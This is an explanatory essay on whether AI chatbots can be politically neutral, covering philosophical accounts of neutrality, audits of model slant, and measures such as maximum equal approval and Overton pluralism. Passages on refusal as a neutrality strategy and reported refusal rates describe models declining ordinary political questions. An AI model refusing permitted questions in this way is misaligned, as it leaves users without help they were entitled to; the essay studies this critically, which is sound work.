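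Suppose a chatbot won't discuss a referendum on police funding. The refusal helps the police union, which can pay for professional advertising, while the opposing campaign depends on volunteers who would have used the chatbot to write leaflets. Equal help for both campaigns might narrow the gap but could easily leave the union ahead. To remove the union's advantage, the developer would have to decide that the volunteers' side is weaker and help it more, but both sides in politics often claim to be the weaker one. The example therefore counts against refusal as an easy way to be neutral, and against any promise of neutral effects. It doesn't show that equal help treats either campaign more favourably.

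Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could tell whether an attempt at neutrality had succeeded, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions and the consequences of an action are always uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials' aims are often hidden or mixed, which is why some theorists would rather judge the justifications that officials give in public. A developer's written principles and its guidance to raters offer similar evidence about AI.

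Political neutrality can be possible even if it is hard to prove. Juries decide what defendants intended without reading their minds, and auditors can observe how a model treats each side by reading its answers, though the result, as with most measurements, is an estimate. Suppose a model gives the better answer to the left in 520 of 1,000 paired prompts and to the right in 480. A perfectly balanced model would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so an honest auditor can report the result as inconclusive. A split of 600 to 400 would almost never happen by chance, so the auditor can report it as slant.

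The last argument is technical. Training text and human raters introduce biases, sometimes by design, and because a model chooses its words partly at random, even one that is neutral on average may sometimes give a slanted answer. This is hard to dispute as an account of present models, but it only describes what developers have managed so far and where slant comes from. A journalist from a fiercely partisan family can still write a balanced report, and readers find out whether it is balanced by reading it. Likewise, lopsided training text is a good reason to test a model's answers, but it doesn't settle the result.

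If a chatbot randomly recommended the Democrat half the time and the Republican half the time when people asked how to vote, its answers would be balanced across a million users, but it would still have told each of them how to vote. Anyone setting a standard for neutrality has to specify whether it applies to each answer or only to the average.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways of approximating it. Iwasa, however, reads the same book by Raz as arguing that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor approximate it.

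The two readings are compatible if the problem is choosing a baseline from which to measure neutrality. Raz gave the example of Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a useful commodity that only one side lacked. If withholding it counts as hindering that side, Uruguay was not neutral when it stayed out. Yet most people would say Uruguay broke its neutrality if it started sending militarily useful supplies after the fighting began. Another philosopher, Wojciech Sadurski, suggested using the help that the warring countries could rationally have expected as the baseline. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can differ too. Without an agreed baseline, nobody can say which of two policies is closer to neutrality.

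An auditor can deal with this by choosing a baseline and stating it. If the standard is equal quality and equal willingness across paired prompts, a model that favours one side in 5 percent of pairs is more neutral than one that does so in 30 percent. Someone who prefers a different baseline can apply it to the same answers. Under Raz's argument, both can still make comparisons, but neither can claim to have the only correct scale.

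Neutrality is also easier when the task is narrow. Raz thought the state faced a comprehensive conflict, because nearly everything it does affects people's chances of living as they wish. Sadurski replied that many conflicts are narrower, and that a dispute over banning obscene books, for instance, calls for neutrality only in that area. Iwasa doubts that a state can achieve even this limited neutrality. A chatbot's task is narrower still when a council asks only that it treat both sides of a budget debate alike.

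### Equal rules and unequal results

The study of Twitter suspensions by Mosleh and colleagues shows how much a policy's effects can differ from its aim. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes how the researchers identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what these people shared in the month before the election, then checked nine months later whose accounts Twitter had suspended. Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, or about 880 and 200 accounts respectively.

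To compare the two groups' behaviour, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the same sites. By either set of ratings, people in the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the other group.

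A politically balanced panel needs more than members from both parties. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* describes one method, which used ratings of sites from 970 Americans. The researchers averaged the ratings from people who preferred the Democrats and those who preferred the Republicans separately, then averaged the two results. If Democrats give a site an average of 2 out of 5 and Republicans give it an average of 4, the site gets 3, however many people from each party responded.

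A rule against sharing links to distrusted sites could lead to more suspensions in one political camp without referring to either, just as a chatbot's filter blocks more messages from the camp that sends more harmful ones. MIT Sloan reports that David Rand, one of the researchers, said even a completely neutral policy against low-quality information would sanction conservatives more. To equalise the numbers in the sample, Twitter would have had to spare about 680 of the Trump supporters it suspended or suspend about 680 more Biden supporters. Unless the two groups had behaved alike, that would have meant applying a different rule to each.

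The researchers found similar differences in sharing in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. Renault and colleagues found that users of X's Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. However, the people in the Twitter study do not represent Americans in general. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so a link to a site rated untrustworthy may have led to an accurate story.

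A platform's reasons for punishing one kind of misconduct and not another also matter. A company that compared several possible rules and picked the one that would hurt conservatives most would have a partisan aim, even if it applied the rule with perfect consistency. A fair test is whether the company would keep the rule if it hurt liberals more instead. Rand says his own argument passes this test because he would still make it if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

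### Facts, values and false balance

A rule about misinformation assumes that someone can tell a false claim from an unpopular opinion. A neutral model needs the same ability, because equal treatment suits only some questions. If a user asks whether the government should require vaccination, a good answer gives the case on both sides. If the user asks whether vaccines cause autism, presenting both answers as equally supported would be false balance, because the evidence is strongly against a link. Fisher and colleagues list false balance among the drawbacks of presenting every side, and warn that pursuing neutrality may lead developers to include poorer information.

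The obvious rule is to follow the evidence on questions of fact and treat the sides equally on questions of value. In the debate over police funding, whether burglaries rose last year is a question of fact, while whether to accept slower police responses in exchange for more social workers is a question of value. Other questions are harder to place, such as whether the budget cut caused the burglaries. That question has a factual answer, but it may not be known yet. If it isn't, a model should say so, because presenting each party's answer as certain would misrepresent the evidence as badly as presenting only one that way.

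People don't always agree on what kind of question they are arguing about. Whether a police force is racist depends partly on its record and partly on what "racist" means, which is itself politically disputed. Fisher and colleagues name "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a hard case for their own scheme for classifying questions. The scientific evidence strongly supports the answer yes, but a developer who classifies questions by whether they are politically controversial will misclassify this one.

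Balanced panels can settle some of these disputes. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* reports that such panels' ratings of news sites correlate extremely highly with those of professional fact-checkers. This is good evidence that fact-checkers' ratings of sites don't merely reflect their politics. It is weaker evidence about any single claim, and the members of a balanced panel can all make the same mistake.

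The harder problem is deciding who judges whether a question is open. If disagreement between the parties is enough, a party can get equal time for a falsehood by asserting it. If experts decide, a party that distrusts them will reject the standard, sometimes with good reason, because experts can present their own preferences as findings. No definition of neutrality avoids this choice, but a developer can at least state whose judgment it relies on and what evidence would change the answer.

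### Wikipedia's working rule

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have faced the same choice for more than two decades. Their neutral point of view policy requires them to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. Editors should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and should not present established facts as opinions. An article on police funding could therefore state last year's burglary figures outright but would attribute the view that the city should cut the budget. The article on the Earth need not give space to the view that it is flat.

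The policy avoids false balance by relying on sources, so disputes shift to which sources are reliable. In 2023 editors decided that Fox News was generally unreliable on politics. A conservative may reasonably see that as a political judgment about whose reporting counts, and an editor may just as reasonably reply that the decision rests on the channel's record of errors.

Research on Wikipedia's neutrality has had mixed results. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, looking for phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more slanted overall. The gap was smaller for articles that editors had revised more often, and there was hardly any difference per word, because Wikipedia's articles are longer. In a 2024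 analysis for the Manhattan Institute, David Rozado found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia's articles to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. That may be bias, or it may partly reflect what those figures did and what reliable sources wrote about them, and as with the Twitter suspensions, the totals alone can't distinguish the two.

Disagreement among Wikipedia editors seems to improve articles. Feng Shi and colleagues (2019) found that politically mixed groups of editors produced better articles than groups that largely agreed, and that the effect was clearest in articles about politics. They measured general quality, not slant, but Greenstein and Zhu's finding about revisions suggests slant may also shrink as more people work on an article. A chatbot writes its answer in seconds for a single reader, and nobody with opposing political views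 edits it first.

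## What would a neutral answer look like in practice?

Because no editor balances each answer, a developer has to decide in advance how a chatbot should handle political questions. Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of neutrality for doing this, each with a drawback. Four apply to a single answer, three to one model's behavior across many answers, and one to all the models on the market.

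### Eight approximations

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "Should our city move part of its police budget to social services?" The table shows what each approximation would mean for that question. M stands for the model, x for the question and M(x) for the answer.

| Approximation | Formal definition | What the resident would get |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | A statement that the chatbot can't help with this |
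| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k | The size of the police budget and the date of the council vote |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The case for moving the money, the case against and any other reasonable view |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A recommendation to move the money, with a note that it leans left |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The same answer that any other resident would get |
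| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use model Mⱼ | The case for moving the money if the resident is liberal, or against it if the resident is conservative |
| System transparency | Mᵢ, B(i) | An answer of any slant, from a model with a published description of its leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k | Different answers from different companies' models |

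Refusal, where the answer has no content (∅), is easy to understand and takes no position, but it leaves the resident with nothing. Even if each refusal looks neutral by itself, the pattern can be partisan if a model refuses one side more often. *POW* (2025), an audit of the positions that models will argue for, found that most models presented left-liberal views, including fairly extreme ones. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal.

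A model using avoidance gives related information but keeps its response at least a set distance in meaning from the direct answer. If the developer sets that distance too high, users get irrelevant facts, and if it is too low, the response may still express an opinion. Facts can also sound like endorsements. Fisher and colleagues imagine a model that avoids a question about school spending by stating that schools currently get 30 percent of the budget. A user could easily take that to mean 30 percent is about right.

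Reasonable pluralism means presenting all m reasonable views, y₁ to yₘ. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, likewise thinks neutral writing should present every main view in its most convincing form. This approach makes answers long, risks false balance, and leads to arguments over which views are "reasonable", a word Rawls deliberately left vague. A duty to present every side can also lead people to avoid the subject. From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led them to avoid controversy, as Hall recounts in *AI’s Political Architecture*.

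Output transparency allows a model to give a slanted answer if it also describes the slant. The resident gets a usable recommendation and a warning, but the warning may not help much. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

Under uniform neutrality, a model should give roughly the same answer when background facts differ, such as where a resident lives. The idea also applies to comparable topics, so a model that expresses a feeling about Donald Trump should express a similar one about Barack Obama. A model can be consistent in this way without being balanced. For example, a chatbot that tells every resident to cut the police budget meets the definition.

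Reflective neutrality is nearly the opposite. It gives a user with bias j a model with the same bias, which suits the user but reduces their exposure to other opinions. Some models already tend in this direction, though no one chose it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered a narrower range of views after a user revealed a belief.

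For system transparency, the developer publishes B(i), a description of the model's overall slant. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that might show how the model leans on economic and social questions, what data it was trained on and who tested it. They warn that a government designing the label could abuse that role by requiring a score for how much each model supports the current leader. Civil society groups could design the label instead, but they have little money and no power to make companies comply.

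Neutrality through diversity lets developers slant individual models as much as they like. The market passes if the variance between the models' answers exceeds a threshold. Because variance doesn't measure balance, a market that ran from the centre to the far left could pass. Users would also need to know each model's slant and consult more than one. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, adds that every widely used model still needs a sensible default for questions its designers never considered, such as which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Models answered that question differently depending on whether the user asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

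A developer can use different approximations for different questions, and Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing among them. The police question would get reasonable pluralism, because it asks for an opinion, doesn't force a viewpoint, and has a few well-known answers that fit in a balanced overview. "Who is the best president?" has too many defensible answers to cover in an overview, so the model would avoid the question or give partial information. For "Where can I vote?", the model would just give the correct answer.

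They also tried the scheme on several models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8 percent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a plain answer. By their standard, it was too even-handed on those questions, though they describe their preferred treatments as subjective. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with 75 percent of the labels they reviewed.

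### Maximum equal approval

Two answers can both present each side and still differ greatly in quality, and reasonable pluralism gives a developer no way to rank them. Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed ranking them by maximum equal approval, which means the best answer is the one with the highest level of approval that opposing sides can share equally. In the original version, evaluators would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective alongside others.

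Stray rejected a simpler goal, that a model should never change anyone's mind. In an experiment in early 2024, talking with several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model until such shifts disappeared, but the model would then have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the evidence might change a user's mind. Maximum equal approval instead allows persuasion, provided that both sides think the presentation was fair.

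Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formula. To apply it to the police question, an evaluator first divides people into those who support moving some of the money and those who oppose it. Both groups then rate several possible answers from 0 to 1, and the evaluator averages each group's ratings. Suppose these are the results:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
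|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for moving the money | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Presents both cases | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Argues against moving the money | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Refuses | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Next, the evaluator discards any answer that another one beats. One answer beats another if at least one side likes it more and neither side likes it less. The two-sided answer beats the refusal, since both sides prefer it by about 0.2. No answer beats any of the remaining three, because switching from one of them to another would please one side less. These three make up the Pareto frontier, where an evaluator can please one side more only by pleasing the other less.

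Finally, the evaluator chooses the answer y on the frontier P(x) with the smallest gap between the two groups' scores, |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|. The two-sided answer wins with a gap of 0.02. The evaluator has to find the frontier first because the refusal, which has no gap, would otherwise have won.

In theory, the frontier should also include an answer that both sides approve of equally. Small changes in wording shift approval slightly, so Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be a continuous curve. It slopes downwards, from answers that one side prefers to answers that the other prefers, so it crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. An evaluator with only a few answers to test can find the one closest to that point, but may not find the point itself.

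Instead of choosing the answer with the smallest gap, an evaluator could choose the one whose lower score is highest, which is known as the maximin rule. Suppose someone writes a fifth answer that scores 0.65 with supporters and 0.90 with opponents. That is 0.01 lower with supporters than the two-sided answer and 0.26 higher with opponents. An evaluator using the smallest-gap rule would reject the fifth answer, while one using the maximin rule would prefer it because its lower score is 0.65 instead of 0.64. Choosing between the rules requires deciding whether equality matters for its own sake or only as protection for the less satisfied side.

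### Testing it on 7,434 Americans

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 disputed policy issues, including abortion, immigration and police funding, and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. For each issue they wrote one question that divided people into two sides. They also collected ten prompts per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of the policy to neutral to strongly against. One neutral prompt asked for an opinion on social workers replacing the police. A charged one taunted people who wanted to keep trans women out of the Olympics by asking what happened to all the gold medals they had predicted.

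Each of the 200 prompts got eight answers, or 1,600 in all. Five were default responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, which were told only to write 150 words with light formatting. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short opening, a condensed version of each one-sided answer in paragraphs of equal length, and a closing remark about trade-offs. Each side went first in half of the balanced answers.

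The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The last column below counts the issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

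| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier (of 20 issues) | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
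| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The balanced answers did best, with an average gap of 0.01. Giving each side an equal paragraph didn't guarantee such a small gap, because one side might have distrusted AI more or thought its own arguments were poorly made. The balanced answers also won on 12 issues under the maximin rule, so the choice of rule mattered little here. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

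Balance lowered approval surprisingly little. Compared with an answer that took their side, conservatives' approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 and liberals' from 0.75 to 0.69, a drop of about 8 percent each. Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by 2 percent at most. The drop in approval was much larger on some issues, at 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on police funding. The researchers think these participants objected to including the other side at all. One wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

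The default responses of four of the five models pleased the liberal side more, by 0.12 for GPT, 0.10 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude. The lean varied by issue. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most models' default responses did better with conservatives.

Grok resembles the refusal in the worked example. Its two scores are almost equal, but it reached the frontier on only one issue because other answers usually pleased both sides more. Its answers were much more popular with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. A developer that reported only the average across issues would make Grok look more neutral than it is.

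Even somewhat charged prompts lowered approval significantly. Models tested with carefully neutral survey questions will therefore probably score better than they would with real users.

The study is good evidence that people who disagree can approve of the same answer, but weaker evidence about any particular answer. Only about 19 people read each answer, so the researchers compared kinds of answers, averaged over the ten prompts for an issue. The comparison between the models' default answers and the balanced answers is also uneven, because GPT wrote the balanced ones with detailed instructions for balance, and the default answers were written without any. Claude or Gemini might have done just as well with the same instructions.

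Even a balanced answer is hard to make satisfying to everyone. Participants rated balanced answers very poorly only 4 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for one-sided answers. But an AI labeller classed 45 percent of the comments from people who disliked a balanced answer as complaints about one-sidedness. This fits the "hostile media effect", a well-established finding that people with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them. Stray suggests that on the most bitter questions, the best achievable answer might win only 20 percent approval from each side.

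### Two sides or seventeen viewpoints

On gun control, the PARETO study divided people into those who wanted stricter measures and those who wanted to protect broad gun rights. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked the same question and found six viewpoints. They define the Overton window as the set of all reasonable answers to a question. An answer's coverage is the share of viewpoints in the window that it represents, and a model's Overton score is its average coverage across questions.

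An answer that represented only two of the six views on guns would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its popularity. It would give the same answer about 0.66, because 61 percent of participants in the example held one of those two views and about 5 percent held the other. Whoever chooses between the versions has to decide whether leaving out a rare opinion is as bad as leaving out a common one.

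The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and collected answers from eight models to 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. An answer counts as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4.

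The eight models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Together they covered only 69 percent of the viewpoints. On gun control, seven of the eight represented none of the six views. On defunding the police, the algorithm found 17 viewpoints, of which OpenAI's o4-mini covered 12 and Llama 3.3 only four. The researchers later used an AI judge to score newer models on 15 political questions, and got 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro.

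Seventeen viewpoints may be too many. About sixty people answered each question, which leaves three or four per viewpoint, and a different sample could well produce different groups. Still, the groups seem to reflect some real differences. Of the statements they voted on, members approved of 85 percent of those from their own group and 49 percent of those from outside it.

The two measures can favour different answers. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a perspective can only improve an Overton score, but it may hurt the answer under maximum equal approval by annoying another group or making the answer too long to read. A reply that listed all 17 views on police funding might get a perfect Overton score but little approval. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking coverage and also validity, meaning whether people hold or would defend the views a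 model presents.

Covering more views may also make a model seem less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' Overton scores with the slant Americans perceived in the Stanford and Dartmouth survey. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a bland, centrist answer can strike both parties as neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

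### Objections to judging neutrality by approval

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that people may approve of an answer that isn't accurate. They chose policy questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect approval to encourage accuracy indirectly, because people will give a lower rating to an answer that uses misleading arguments against their side.

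That is plausible when one side has a reason to catch the error. If an answer invents a crime figure to defend the police budget, people who want to cut the budget will probably object. But if both sides wrongly believe that burglaries rose last year, an answer that repeats the mistake could win equal approval, and correcting it could lose approval from both. The researchers leave testing this to future work. Until someone tests it, a developer who uses maximum equal approval needs a separate check on facts.

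Stray would go further than many people in accommodating factual error. He thinks a chatbot should normally treat the Earth as round, but when a user believes the Earth is flat, it should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth will be more convincing. Stray thinks leaving out the user's perspective would be disrespectful. But this approach is hard to distinguish from false balance, and the case for equal approval is much stronger where the evidence can't settle the question.

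Dividing people into two sides also leaves some of them out. A resident who wants more money for both the police and social services has no natural place in the study's question about police funding. Stray and colleagues reply that their definition works with more than two groups, and that an algorithm could find the groups from survey data. They suggest a rule for dividing n people into k sides that gives representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. In a town of 1,000 people with four sides, only groups of at least 250 would be guaranteed representation, so a group of 100 might get none. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit.

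If a minority counts as a side, its approval carries as much weight as the majority's, even when 90 percent of residents hold one view and 10 percent the other. This makes it more important to decide carefully which groups count, and Stray warns that someone could cheat by making a fringe view look popular in a model's training data. Some people will also object to giving a repugnant minority equal weight. Stray and colleagues would exclude incitement to imminent violence, but they argue that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy.

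A related criticism is that equal treatment of unequal sides preserves the inequality, as when the father in Montefiore's example helps both children equally. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that equal weighting helps minorities. They also argue that openly favouring one side would drive the other to a different source of information, and that both sides may claim to be the weaker one. The first argument fails when a small group holds most of the power, such as wealthy people in a debate about taxing them. The researchers accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better, but they don't say when.

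The evidence is also entirely American. The participants came from an online panel, were mostly women, and had an average age of 40. The researchers want to see the method tried in other countries, and the method doesn't depend on a left-right divide. Even in the American sample, most people took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on the four issues, and opinions about labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left-right split. But the scores may not apply in other countries. An answer on gun control that satisfies both American camps could look extreme to nearly everyone in a country with few guns.

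Evaluators who use the method have to choose the issues and word the questions that define the sides, and small differences in wording can matter. The study's published question on student debt asks about cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but its list of the positions shown to participants mentions no amount. Someone who would cancel $10,000 but not a whole loan could reasonably have picked either side. Stray and colleagues chose their issues by hand, and suggest that future evaluators could draw them from opinion surveys or legislators' votes. That would reduce the researchers' discretion, but whoever wrote the survey or set the legislature's agenda would still influence which disagreements counted.

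## How do current models answer political questions?

In the PARETO study, most models' default responses pleased liberals more than conservatives. The larger Stanford and Dartmouth survey, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, found a similar lean in 2025. Participants compared answers from 24 models from eight companies head to head, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 assessments of slant, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*.

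### What Democrats and Republicans both saw

Harrison reports that participants thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger, but the two parties agreed on its direction.

The agreement between Republicans and Democrats matters because partisans tend to see even careful coverage as hostile to their own side, which is known as the hostile media effect. If only Republicans had seen a left-wing slant, this effect might have explained it. But it should also have led Democrats to find the answers too conservative, and they mostly saw a left-wing slant too.

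However, participants judged slant, not accuracy, and Hall acknowledges that people may not see a factually correct answer as neutral. This is less of a problem because many of the questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, depend more on values than on facts. Hall and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

Participants saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. On average, answers from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Elon Musk's xAI advertised its commitment to unbiased output, but both Democrats and Republicans rated its models the second most left-leaning.

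The researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. A Google model then answered the death penalty question by giving strong arguments for both sides and noting that the states remain divided. Participants found such answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to use a model that wrote them. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans. This remedy is easy to apply because it requires no retraining, but part of the improvement may be in tone. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words like "complex" and "balance", which can make an answer sound fair without adding to the weaker side's case.

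Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers over ones that agreed with their party, but the PARETO participants slightly preferred answers that took their own side.

### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026 Schaul used the same researchers' questions to test six newer models for The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without the first person. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

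OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones just once. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than 90 percent of the time. Schaul's text has no percentage for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but the chart published with it does. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the chart's figures for answers with only left-leaning arguments:

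| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Claude gave both sides in the other 57 percent of its answers, so it never gave only the right's case. Grok gave only the right's case more often than any other model, including on trans rights. The two are close together in the table even though Claude was more often balanced and Grok more often gave only one side's case. The gap between them is also small. If the test had 30 questions, which would fit the percentages, Claude gave 13 left-only answers and Grok 12.

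Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built its model Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", but half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers in The Post's test. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The Post had asked every question five times to check for flukes, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

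Anthropic's point about length is partly right. Thirty words are enough to give both sides of the police question, as this 21-word answer does: "Supporters say social workers handle some emergencies better than police; opponents say smaller police budgets mean slower responses and more crime." Gemini gave both sides on nearly every topic. But a model that writes balanced essays might drop the second side when it has to be brief, so the test probably overstates how one-sided longer answers are. The Post also used its own system prompt, without the instructions on political balance that Anthropic gives Claude in its consumer app.

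A high score for balance doesn't always mean that a model answered well. Only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources, which was that it could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Where that is true, the Post scores a sound answer as biased.

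The results also differ from those of 2025. DeepSeek went from near neutral to the second most left-leaning, while Grok went from the second most slanted to giving the second fewest left-only answers. Both the models and the scoring had changed, so the two tests can't show whether either company altered its model's politics. However, Brookings researchers concluded from their political quizzes that models had generally not changed since politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

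### Anthropic's paired prompts

The developers' own tests give much more flattering results. Anthropic published these even-handedness scores in November 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regards the differences between the top four as very small. Many of the paired prompts ask for a persuasive essay, a story or a joke from one political side, so a model can score well by helping both sides equally. The Post's questions leave the model to decide which side to present. A model could easily do well on the paired prompts and badly on the Post's questions, because a model that helps both sides equally when asked may still favor one when the choice is its own.

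The test also measures how often a model acknowledges the opposing view and how often it refuses to answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46 percent of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent, Grok 4 in 34 percent and Llama 4 in 31 percent. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent, followed by Opus 4.1 at 5 percent and Sonnet 4.5 at 3 percent. Grok 4 almost never refused.

The scores allow only a rough comparison between companies. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it says system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with its usual system prompt. Llama's low score is also uncertain. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama, according to Anthropic's appendix. The published scores also don't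 show which side got the better answer when a pair failed. A model that fails 5 percent of pairs gets the same score whether the failures all hurt the right or hurt both sides equally.

Newer Claude models have scored a little higher. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, before the midterm elections, the company reported 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs as in 2025, the rise from 95 to 99 percent means that failures fell from about 68 to about 14.

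The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website whose work deserves some caution, examined Anthropic's 99 percent even-handedness score in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). It found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the score in the Anthropic pages it checked. It also ran its own small test with graders from other companies. One grader passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and the other passed each model on 35.

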